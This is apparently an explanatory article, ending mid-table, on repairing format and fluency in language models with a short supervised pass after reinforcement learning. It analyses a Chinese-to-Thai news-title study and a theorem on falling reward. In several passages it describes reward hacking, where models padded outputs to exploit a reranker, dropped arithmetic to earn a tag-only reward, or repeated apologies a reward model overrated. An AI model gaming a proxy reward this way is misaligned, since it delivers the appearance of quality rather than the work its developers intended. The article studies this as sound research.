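# Recovering format and fluency after reward-driven reinforcement learning with a short supervised pass: when it works and what it costs

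## What reward training damages and what a supervised recovery pass does

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns language and a good deal of knowledge through pre-training on a vast body of text. Post-training then makes it usable, mainly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict given target outputs token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

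Developers commonly run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and reinforcement learning (RL) second. The model between the two stages is the cold-start model, and the model after RL is the RL checkpoint. RL can teach skills for which nobody has written good examples. But it optimises only the score, so an RL checkpoint may do its task better but write worse, with padded sentences, repeated phrases, a broken layout or words from the wrong language. A recovery pass is a short run of SFT on good outputs after RL to repair such damage. It is hard to establish whether the repair preserves the useful effects of RL.

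### The two objectives and the KL penalty

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, put both methods in one notation. Let x be an input, y an output, and π_θ(y | x) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives y in answer to x. (RL researchers call the model a policy.) SFT takes a dataset D of input-output pairs and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

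The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so this loss is a sum over tokens. A target token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model already gives it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01. SFT therefore pushes hardest on the target tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability.

RL maximises the expected reward r(x, y), with y drawn from the model itself. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model, the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the cold-start model:

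$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the model's own outputs, of the logarithm of π_θ / π_ref. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when the trained model favours text that is improbable under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a stray English word in a Thai sentence a probability of 0.001 and RL has raised it to 0.2. That token contributes log 200, or about 5.3, which becomes a penalty of about 0.2 when β is 0.04. If the stray word increases the reward by more than this, RL will still favour it. Because the penalty measures only distance from the reference policy, it penalises a useful new reasoning step as much as the English word if both were equally improbable under that policy.

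The main difference between the two methods' formulas is where y comes from. RL can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally, while SFT can teach it to produce text it would almost never have written. Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT exactly as RL with a reward that is given only for an exact copy of the reference output and is larger when the model was less likely to produce that copy.

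### A group of four outputs under GRPO

Several of the experiments on recovery use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of outputs for each input, and the reward scores each one. The algorithm calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of every token in an output if its advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and the KL penalty enters the loss directly. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, β = 0.04 and a learning rate of 0.000001.

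Suppose the task is to summarize a news report in one sentence, and the reward is the share of ten key facts that the sentence mentions. Four outputs are enough to show the effect.

| Output | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a run-on sentence with nine facts | 40 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B: an ordinary sentence with six facts | 20 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C: an ordinary sentence with six facts | 20 | 0.6 | 0 |
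| D: a crisp sentence with three facts | 10 | 0.3 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. The update makes every token of A more probable, including its needless connectives and the comma that should have been a full stop, and every token of D less probable, even though D was the best written of the four. This calculation cannot reinforce A's facts while penalizing its syntax.

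Length also affects training because the *DeepSeekMath* objective averages over the tokens of each output, so a bad forty-token output gets a quarter of the downward push per token that an equally bad ten-token output gets. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that this kind of averaging introduces length biases. If all four outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

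### When a higher score stops meaning a better output

The share of facts mentioned is a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for what the trainers want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise of such training, that raising the expected value of a good proxy should also raise the expected value of the true reward. Over-optimisation is training past the point where this holds. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model also scores well on new examples, but only as measured by the proxy, whose gains no longer reliably mean gains in the true reward.

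Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the historical reference for the effect. Human judgement is expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and a language model then trained against a proxy while the researchers tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under RL followed

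$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the score returns to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. Beyond that distance the trained model is worse than the one from which RL began. A KL penalty did not change this curve in their experiments; it acted like stopping early, though they cautioned that the result could depend on their settings.

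Reward training can cause this damage with little drift from the original model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO and compared it before and after on 320 held-out examples. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The outputs grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller held-out set of 84 examples, accuracy had already dropped from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45 of 476, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Gao and colleagues had noted that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget.

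Updating the reward model does not reliably prevent over-optimisation either. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy reward model that predicted only a single score was over-optimised within 200 RL steps on every iteration, even after updates had corrected it.

Still, an imperfect proxy does not always produce a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that is wrong by a constant and so ranks all outputs correctly. GRPO would cancel that error when it subtracts the group mean. The harmful errors vary with something the model can change, and length is the easiest to change.

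### Damage to form, and why meaning needs its own measure

Here, "form" refers to length, layout, language and fluency, and "meaning" refers to whether the content is right and complete. Reward training usually damages form in one of a few ways.

Verbosity is the most familiar problem, and it appeared in a model trained to write Thai news titles. Repetition can come from quirks of a learned reward model. Lambert describes models that repeat rare tokens because the reward model scores them highly, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that came to give apologies high scores, after which the policy produced them persistently until training collapsed. Templates break when the reward depends on the answer but not on the layout around it. Languages mix for a similar reason, as in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because a reward for the final answer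 does not depend on the language of the steps before it.

A small open experiment measured format and correctness separately. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 grade-school math problems, and the prompt asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags. The three runs differed only in what they rewarded. For each run, the experiment recorded whether the output contained the tags and whether its last number was the correct answer.

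| What the reward counted | Format, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right answer anywhere in the output | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both, with answers weighted 0.7 and tags 0.3 | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The first run reached a perfect reward but lost nearly all its arithmetic ability. Most of the loss had happened by the first check, at step 20, when accuracy was 0.060. Once almost every output carried the tags, the rewards within a group were equal and the advantages were close to zero, so there was no signal left to restore accuracy. The second run produced somewhat better answers but ruined the template, which is the damage a recovery pass is meant to repair. The third run suggests that adding a format term to the reward can prevent this damage. Each run used a single random seed and 50 evaluation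 problems, so the accuracy gains of about 0.07 are weak evidence. The collapse from 0.228 to 0.025 is much harder to attribute to chance.

The small experiment's result does not generalise, however. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained with a reward for format alone in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, and accuracy rose. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialised for mathematics, the average over three benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 51.6, compared with 53.0 with a reward for correct answers. The two runs had similar accuracy for about 15 steps, and then the format-only run levelled off. Xin and colleagues think the format reward brought out ability that the model already had but used badly. The gap between the two rewards was wider for a Llama model, which went from 18.7 to 30.4 with the format reward and to 38.7 with the correctness reward. Together with the small experiment,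 these results show that a perfect format score does not indicate whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

A strict answer parser can also make better formatting look like better mathematics. In another run of the small experiment, the reward accepted an answer only if it was inside the tags. Accuracy measured this way rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while tag use rose from 0.417 to 0.890. When the last number in the response was counted as the answer instead, accuracy ended at 0.282, compared with 0.265 for the untrained model. Almost all the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore came from using the tags more often. A strict parser would also overstate the accuracy gain from a recovery pass that restores a template.

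A model can also get worse while its reward stays steady. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's reward stayed at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward was an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer.

### The choices that make up a recovery pass

If RL has made the closing tag or the end-of-output token improbable, those tokens carry a large SFT loss in every reference example, so a short supervised pass on a small dataset may be enough to restore them. As a precedent, Jiang and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2023), who got strong general behaviour from about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. But the loss penalises all disagreement with the reference outputs in the same way, so where the RL checkpoint has learned to include a fact that the reference output leaves out, SFT trains it to leave the fact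 out.

How far this goes depends on a few settings. The pass normally starts from the RL checkpoint, but some developers go back to an earlier model and use the RL checkpoint only to write the training text. The reference data, meaning the examples used in the pass, may come from people, from a stronger model, or from the RL checkpoint's own outputs after rejection sampling, which keeps only those that pass a check. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the source of the text as the main divide in the field, because outside text can introduce behaviour that the model would not reliably produce, while the model's own text corrects it in the situations it actually encounters. For a recovery pass, outside text provides better examples of form but puts whatever RL added at greater risk.

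A recovery pass with few updates can still move the weights far, because the learning rate sets the size of each update. Training on 1,000 examples for 3 epochs, or complete runs through the data, in batches of 32 takes about 94 updates. Under a common optimiser such as Adam, which evens out the scale of the gradients, an update at a learning rate of 0.00002 moves the weights roughly twenty times as far as one at the rate that *DeepSeekMath* used for RL.

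### What would show that the gains survived

A sound test needs four models: the cold-start model, the RL checkpoint, the recovered model, and a control made by giving the cold-start model the same extra SFT without RL. All four need separate scores for form and meaning on the same held-out inputs.

- The RL checkpoint against the cold-start model gives the gain in meaning and the damage to form. Without a gain here there is nothing to preserve.
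- The recovered model against the RL checkpoint gives what the pass restored and what it cost.
- The recovered model against the cold-start model gives the net result of both stages.
- The recovered model against the control gives the part of that result that depends on RL.

The control is easy to leave out and can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the cold-start model has an accuracy of 50, the RL checkpoint 60 and the recovered model 58. The recovered model seems to have kept eight of the ten points gained in RL. But if the control, which gets the extra SFT without RL, scores 57, the extra SFT alone accounts for seven of those eight points and RL for only one.

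Even with all four models in place, the choice of measures can mislead. The proxy reward is a poor measure of the recovered model, because its score falls both when the pass removes padding and when it removes content. Word overlap with reference outputs can overrate the recovered model. If the test references share a source with the recovery data, a model that has only picked up their style will score higher. Decoding settings also affect scores. In the small experiment, the untrained model scored about 0.44 when it always took the most probable token and 0.265 when it sampled, a difference larger than any accuracy gain from RL in that study.

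## Chinese-to-Thai news titles: train, reinforce, recover

In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a training method, SG-SRL, around a recovery pass. They wanted a small model to turn Chinese news into Thai titles with only 10,000 Thai examples. SFT needs a Thai reference output for every Chinese input, so it cannot use the much larger supply of untranslated Chinese news. RL can use that news if a reward can compare a Chinese input directly with a Thai output. They report that the reward they chose taught the model to capture more of the news but also made the titles several times too long. They accepted this damage, treated RL as a middle stage, and repaired the model afterwards with SFT.

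### Three stages on a small model

The Thai experiments start from SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters and weak support for Thai. The news comes from *CNewSum* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 304,307 Chinese documents with human-written summaries. Su and colleagues translated 15,000 of its Chinese titles into Thai but do not name the translator or translation system. They trained on 10,000 of these pairs and kept 5,000 for evaluation. For RL, they used another 100,000 Chinese examples, without Thai translations, as inputs. The three sets do not overlap.

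| Stage | Method | Data | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | SFT | 10,000 Chinese-Thai pairs | 3 |
| Reinforce | GRPO | 100,000 Chinese texts | 2 |
| Recover | SFT | the same 10,000 pairs | 1 |

The first stage produces the cold-start model, which also serves as the reference policy during GRPO. The first and third stages minimise the same loss on the same data, but differ in their starting weights and number of epochs.

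A typical reference "title" in this task is probably a summary of a sentence or two. The references average 162.1 Thai characters, which is long for a headline, and Su and colleagues elsewhere describe the task as cross-lingual summarization. A summary has room for more facts than a headline, so a reward for covering the source conflicts less with the task than the word "title" suggests.

The recovery pass uses 10,000 examples, while RL uses 200,000 inputs and samples several outputs for each. Whether the pass therefore changes the model only slightly depends on the learning rate, and the May 2026 version of the paper gives no learning rate or batch size for any stage. As a rough guide, a companion paper from the same group, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Su, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used batches of 32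 and a learning rate of 0.00002 for SFT, and a learning rate of 0.0000005 for GRPO. With those settings, the recovery pass would take about 313 updates, each moving the weights roughly forty times as far as an RL update.

### The reward, with one output scored

The main part of the reward comes from a reranker, a kind of model that search engines use to judge how relevant a document is to a query. Su and colleagues supply the Chinese text as the query and the Thai output as the document, then ask the reranker whether the two match. It gives a raw score z⁺ to the answer "yes" and z⁻ to the answer "no". The reward is the probability of "yes" when these are the only two choices:

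$$r^{\text{rank}} = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+} + e^{z^-}}.$$

This formula needs no Thai reference, which is why it works on untranslated news. But it measures relevance, and a longer output can mention more of the source and so appear more relevant. Su and colleagues therefore add three safeguards:

$$r = g\,\max\left(r^{\text{rank}} - 0.20\,p^{\text{len}} - 0.05\,p^{\text{rep}},\; 0\right).$$

The language gate g is 1 if the output is mostly Thai, has no Chinese characters and has little Latin script. Otherwise g is 0, and so is the reward. The length penalty p^len starts when an output exceeds 2.5 times the current batch's median token length and rises linearly until the output reaches 5 times the median. The repetition penalty p^rep starts when repeats make up more than 15% of the output's four-token sequences.

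Suppose the median output in a batch has 50 tokens and one output has 175. If the length penalty runs from 0 to 1 over its range, the long output scores as follows.

| Component | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | z⁺ = 2.0, z⁻ = −0.4 | 0.917 |
| Length | 175 / 50 = 3.5, so p^len = (3.5 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.4 | −0.080 |
| Repetition | 12% repeated sequences, below the threshold | 0 |
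| Language gate | Thai only | × 1 |
| Reward | | 0.837 |

A concise output of 50 tokens that leaves out a few details might get 0.731 from the reranker. No penalties apply, so its reward is also 0.731, and GRPO favours the output that is three and a half times as long. Even an output five times the median length, which incurs the full 0.20 penalty, would earn a higher reward if the reranker gave it 0.95. The safeguards are thus quite lenient about length, whereas a single Chinese character would reduce any of these rewards to zero.

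The length penalty is also relative to the median output length, so it restrains outputs that are much longer than others in the batch but cannot stop the whole batch from growing together. If training doubles the length of every output, the median doubles too, and a 175-token output is then only 1.75 times the median and receives no penalty. The KL penalty could slow such growth, but Su and colleagues do not report its strength.

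### Four versions of the RL stage

Su and colleagues compared four versions of RL before any recovery. All four started from the same cold-start model and trained on the same Chinese texts. A language model judged their outputs on five scales. The first three concern meaning and measure whether the output preserves the people, places and quantities (entity), the main action (event), and the facts without inventing any (factual). The last two concern form. The paper does not state the range of the scales, but one average is 0.976, so they must include zero.

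| RL version | Entity | Event | Factual | Fluency | Conciseness | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 2.331 | 2.887 | 2.363 | 2.194 | 1.738 | 531.7 |
| No length or repetition penalty | 1.777 | 2.166 | 1.776 | 1.583 | 1.219 | 866.6 |
| Strict length control | 1.401 | 1.638 | 1.393 | 1.194 | 1.595 | 179.7 |
| Main reward, Dr. GRPO | 1.441 | 1.549 | 1.428 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 708.9 |

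With the main reward, the outputs were 3.3 times as long as the reference titles, and without the length and repetition penalties they were 5.3 times as long. The strict version of the reward set an absolute length limit based on the source text instead of comparing each output with its batch. Its outputs were close to the references' 162.1 characters, but their scores for meaning were little more than half those of the main version.

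Su and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a tight length limit keeps the model from exploring ways to express the source in Thai. If they are right, it is better to allow long outputs during RL and shorten them later. The table only partly supports this. Removing the penalties made the outputs longer but lowered the scores for meaning, so extra length did not always help. Strict control also halved fluency, and it scored below the main version even on conciseness, though its outputs were a third as long. This looks more like a training run that went wrong in general than a trade of facts for brevity.

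The scoring procedure may add to the pattern. One judge gave all five scores in a single response, so a poor general impression of an output could lower its scores for meaning as well as form.

Strict control is also only one setting of one penalty. Su and colleagues report no milder absolute limit between the two extremes, and a well-tuned one might have produced both reasonable length and good content. The companion paper gives their view some further support. There, adding a length constraint when training a translation model with RL did not improve the output and lowered the model's score on a Chinese reading test by about 2 points. Another way to address reward hacking is to improve the reward itself. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in RL for translation, and its model outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 language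 directions. Nobody has compared this approach with SG-SRL on the same task.

The fourth version replaced GRPO with Dr. GRPO to test whether the algorithm itself caused the verbosity. Dr. GRPO is a variant that removes GRPO's length-biased averaging over tokens and its division by the standard deviation. The outputs still averaged 708.9 characters and received the lowest scores overall. Su and colleagues conclude that the reward is mainly to blame, which is reasonable for the length, since changing the algorithm did not fix it. It is less clear why Dr. GRPO did so much worse than GRPO with the same reward. Such a large difference between two related algorithms raises the question of how much the results vary from run to run, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

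The table has no row for the cold-start model, which all four RL versions started from. Readers can use the table to rank the four versions, but not to tell whether any of them captured the news better than the cold-start model.

### The titles after recovery

For the main result, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash judged outputs on the 5,000 held-out examples. It received the Chinese source and a set of Thai candidates in random order, and assessed adequacy, faithfulness, fluency and conciseness. Su and colleagues left the reranker out of the evaluation because it would have overrated any model that had learned to exploit it with long outputs.

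In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the recovered model to the cold-start model in 3,613 cases (72.3%), preferred the cold-start model in 1,378, and called 9 ties. In a second test, it ranked both models' titles together with the reference title.

| Candidate | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference title | 3,723 | 865 | 412 | 1.58 |
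| Recovered model | 995 | 2,602 | 1,403 | 0.64 |
| Cold-start model | 282 | 1,533 | 3,185 | −0.22 |

First place earned two points, second place earned one, and third place lost one. The counts imply that the recovered model ranked above the cold-start model in 66% to 72% of cases, which agrees well with the direct comparison. They also imply that it ranked above the reference title in 20% to 26% of cases.

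With 5,000 examples, the random choice of test items could shift the result by little more than a percentage point either way. The judge and the single training run are larger sources of uncertainty. Language-model judges often give higher scores to longer, more detailed answers, and Su and colleagues do not report the length of the recovered model's titles. If the recovery pass shortened them only to, say, 250 characters, some of the wins could come from detail that a newspaper editor would not want. Su and colleagues also call the 5,000 examples a development set, which usually means data used to choose settings, and they report no separate final test set for titles.

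Each verdict combines form and meaning, so a win could mean that the recovered model included more of the news, wrote better Thai, or both.

### A test on long translations

A smaller test did separate the two. Su and colleagues assembled 100 Chinese passages of more than 500 characters with help from GPT-5.5, checked them by hand, and had three models translate them into Thai. None of the SG-SRL training stages had included translating long passages. In the table, BLEU measures word-sequence overlap with a reference translation, where 1 is a perfect match. The other columns are scores from a language-model judge.

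| Model | BLEU | Entity | Event | Factual | Thai fluency | Completeness | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B before training | 0.11 | 2.60 | 2.80 | 2.72 | 2.42 | 2.68 | 2.644 |
| Cold-start model | 0.14 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.68 | 3.24 | 2.18 | 2.700 |
| Recovered model | 0.17 | 3.42 | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.404 |

The first round of SFT improved the model's Thai but made its translations less complete, as one might expect after three epochs of training on short titles. The recovered model wrote equally fluent Thai and did much better on everything else. It scored 1.08 higher than the cold-start model on completeness and 0.84 higher on factual accuracy.

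The rise in completeness to 3.26 is the paper's best evidence that something useful from RL survived. The extra epoch of SFT is unlikely to have produced it, because the first three epochs on the same titles had lowered completeness from 2.68 to 2.18.

It is less certain what survived. RL had taught the model to write at length, which hurts a title but helps when translating a long passage. A model that was still somewhat verbose would omit less, and that alone would raise its completeness score. The gains in factual accuracy are harder to explain this way, because padding tends to introduce errors. Still, a judge may mark an unfinished translation down on every scale, and the paper doesn't report output lengths for this test either.

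Su and colleagues also tested the three models on short titles and found very similar BLEU scores, though the paper gives no figures. They attribute the similarity to short titles containing few names and events, which leaves little for better coverage to improve.

### What the evidence allows about preserved gains

Su and colleagues claim that recovery restores fluency, conciseness and format while preserving the gains in meaning. Testing this claim requires scoring four models on the same scale, but the May 2026 version of the paper covers some of the models more fully than others.

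| Model | Separate scores for form and meaning on titles | Overall preference on titles | Long translation | Mean title length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start model | none | yes | 2.700 | none |
| RL checkpoint | average 2.303 | none | none | 531.7 |
| Recovered model | none | yes | 3.404 | none |
| Cold-start model with a fourth epoch of SFT | none | none | none | none |

No column contains both the RL checkpoint and the recovered model. The scores of 2.303 and 3.404 come from different tasks and different judging instructions, so the gap of about one point between them does not measure how much recovery improved the model. The experiment therefore does not show what share of RL's gain the recovery pass kept. The recovered model could have beaten the cold-start model whether recovery kept nearly all of that gain or lost half of it.

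Even conciseness was not measured directly after recovery. The RL checkpoint's titles were clearly too long, and the recovered model won a comparison in which conciseness was one of four criteria. The average length of the recovered model's titles would have shown whether conciseness was restored, but it was not reported.

The missing fourth-epoch control affects the titles more than the long translations. The recovered model had four passes over the 10,000 pairs and the cold-start model had three, so part of the 72.3% could come from extra practice with Thai titles. The 45-point margin seems too large for one extra epoch to explain, especially since models that repeat a small dataset often stop improving or begin to memorise it. But this is a guess, which training the cold-start model for a fourth epoch would have tested.

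A comparison with ordinary SFT on more translated titles would also be useful. Since the team could obtain Thai translations of 15,000 titles, it could perhaps have translated the other 100,000 the same way and trained on them. Outperforming a model trained on only 10,000 pairs does not show that RL is the best use of the additional Chinese text.

The Thai references are translations made for the study, so recovery teaches the model to write like whatever produced them. This does not give the recovered model an unfair advantage over the cold-start model, which learned from the same references. However, the evidence for restored fluency in the May version comes from a language model that compared translated text with other translated text. No Thai speaker took part in the reported evaluation.

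These gaps matter because SFT after RL can undo the gains from RL. A theorem predicts that it lowers the trained reward under certain conditions, and in competition mathematics it erased most of the improvement.

### The conference version and the question of replication

A later version of the paper, in the main proceedings of the leading language-processing conference EMNLP 2026, addresses several of these objections. According to its abstract, SG-SRL also outperforms continued pre-training on the Chinese text alone and SFT on synthetic data. The second baseline is close to the comparison with machine-translated titles. The abstract also reports that human preferences and measures unrelated to the training reward agree with the original result.

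Its most relevant addition is a set of experiments that vary the recovery pass. According to the abstract, the data and intensity of recovery jointly control how much meaning the model retains and how much form it regains. This is more cautious than the May version's claim that one epoch restores form and preserves the gains. It implies that developers have to tune the pass, because too little recovery will leave the damage and too much may remove what the model learned from RL. The abstract gives no figures for the trade-off, and its list of baselines does not include a cold-start model with an extra epoch of SFT.

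Outside researchers would have difficulty checking the May result because the paper does not name the reranker or the translator and omits the main training settings. In mid-June 2026, the paper's Hugging Face page listed no models, datasets or demonstrations. There appears to be no independent replication.

### Other rewards, and the Tibetan experiment

A recovery pass is necessary only if the reward damages the output, so Su and colleagues also tried a reward that is harder to exploit by making outputs longer. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the output's vector and the source's. Adding words to the output does not necessarily bring the two vectors closer.

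In the Thai task, Su and colleagues replaced the reranker with similarity scores from Qwen3-8B-Embedding. The outputs were much shorter, but the model learned less about meaning and remained weaker than the reranker version after recovery. They attribute this to scores that clustered between 55 and 70, with good and bad outputs close together. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, so it would stretch a narrow range to the usual size, but it would stretch the noise too. A model learns little from a reward whose random errors are as large as the real differences in quality. The paper has no table of results for this test, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown. If the disadvantage is real, the embedding reward was less useful as well as less damaging, and the reranker with a recovery pass was the better choice.

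No language model was good enough at Tibetan to act as a reranker, so Su and colleagues trained an embedding model on 100,000 pairs of Chinese and Tibetan image captions from *FTibSuite* (2026), a collection of resources for Tibetan vision-language models. They started from CINO, an encoder for minority languages in China, and trained it to place matching captions close together and mismatched ones far apart. Then they ran RL on Chinese-to-Tibetan generation twice, comparing the output with the Tibetan caption in one run and the Chinese caption in the other.

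Their table contains only the two RL models, so it doesn't show whether RL improved on the cold-start model. The companion paper seems to include the missing comparison. Its results cover the cold-start model and an RL model with exactly the same two scores as the version with the Tibetan caption.

| Tibetan model | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start model | 0.3953 | 0.5593 | companion paper |
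| RL, compared with the Tibetan caption | 0.4519 | 0.7164 | both papers |
| RL, compared with the Chinese caption | 0.4523 | 0.7011 | SG-SRL paper |

A match to four decimal places in both columns is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the two papers probably describe the same run. But the SG-SRL paper reports 10,000 pairs for the cold start and 80,000 for RL, while the companion paper reports 5,000 and about 90,000. One description is presumably wrong, so the borrowed cold-start row is useful only with the caveat that the amount of data behind it is uncertain.

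If the row does belong there, RL raised BLEU by about 0.057. The larger rise in similarity is weaker evidence, because the encoder that measured it may also have provided the reward. The Chinese caption worked about as well as the Tibetan one, which suggests that the reward can work without a Tibetan reference. But the encoder was trained on the same collection of paired captions, so the experiment still used Tibetan data. Neither paper reports a recovery pass on this model, so the Tibetan results don't show whether recovery preserves a gain.

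### What narrow supervised training cost in the companion paper

The companion paper is also relevant to recovery because it measures how SFT on a narrow range of text affects a model's other abilities. The team used Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and a reward that combined embedding similarity with a check for mixed scripts. In a comparison of rewards that all included BLEU, removing the check lowered similarity from 0.6175 to 0.2312, as the model began to mix Tibetan and Chinese.

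They compared two ways of using the same translation data: a cold start on 5,000 pairs followed by RL on the rest, and SFT on everything. SFT did clearly better on the task, with a BLEU score of 0.6006 against 0.4519, and a language-model judge preferred it in 59.2% of cases against 33.5% for RL. But the SFT model did worse on CMRC, a Chinese reading comprehension test that neither model had trained for, averaging 41.82 against the RL model's 46.97. On a second task, writing Tibetan headlines, the models' CMRC scores differed by less than a point, and the judge preferred the RL model by 51.2% to 35.1%.

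The team attributes the loss to SFT's demand for exact wording. The learning rates may also explain it, since SFT ran for three epochs at forty times the rate of RL, and larger updates can cause more forgetting whatever the objective. The results table shows that RL preserved more than SFT, but it omits the original model's CMRC score, so it cannot confirm the paper's description of "near-zero forgetting". A separate measurement suggests some loss under both methods. The average negative log-probability of tokens in CMRC passages rose from 2.61 to 2.85 after RL and to 3.25 after SFT, where a higher value means the model predicts the text less well.

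A recovery pass is also SFT on a narrow set of outputs, so it could do similar harm. The harm would probably be smaller, since one epoch on 10,000 pairs is far less training than three epochs on nearly ten times as many. Su and colleagues did not report any test of Chinese comprehension or other general abilities after their recovery pass, so their results show only how it affected the titles.

Another experiment in the companion paper resembles a recovery pass, although its purpose was to test transfer between tasks. The team gave the two translation models and the original Qwen model the same SFT on 1,000 Tibetan headlines. The model that had been through RL reached a similarity of 0.5690, against 0.5456 for the one trained by SFT alone and 0.4695 for the original. The two translation models scored almost equally on word overlap with the reference headlines, at 0.1918 (RL) and 0.1935 (SFT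 alone), and both beat the original model's 0.1585. So the Tibetan that the RL model had learned was still useful after a short supervised pass on a new task. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from RL, because that model had also received the cold start on 5,000 pairs, and the team did not train the cold-start model on the same 1,000 headlines for comparison.

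## Why a recovery pass lowers the trained reward: theory and a grammar-judgement test

Su and colleagues' recovered model beat their cold-start model at Thai titles, but in competition mathematics a supervised pass after RL erased most of the gain. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (January 2026), Niu, Bai and colleagues argue that whichever method comes second unavoidably undoes some of the first one's gains. They present two theorems, one showing that RL after SFT raises the SFT loss and the other that SFT after RL lowers the reward.

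The theorem about falling reward would apply to every recovery pass, but its proof has a gap. Even a complete proof would not show whether the outputs get worse, because the reward is usually a proxy for output quality.

### The policy that RL aims for

The theorem that RL raises the SFT loss builds on the exact solution of the RL objective with a KL penalty. The proof that SFT lowers the reward does not use this solution, but the solution helps to check its claim. For a single input x, call the penalised objective J_β. Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the reward and the penalty fit under one logarithm:

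$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The numerator gives each output a positive weight. Dividing the weights by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

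Substituting π* into the objective leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this derivation line by line. The term β log Z(x) is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior belief about good outputs and the reward as evidence that updates it.

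To illustrate the formula, suppose a summary can be accurate or wrong, and concise or verbose, so there are four possible outputs. The proxy reward gives one point for accuracy and, by mistake, one point for verbosity. With β = 0.5, the optimum is as follows.

| Output | Reference policy | Reward | e^(r/β) | Weight | RL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, concise | 0.35 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.586 | 0.415 |
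| Accurate, verbose | 0.05 | 2 | 54.60 | 2.730 | 0.438 |
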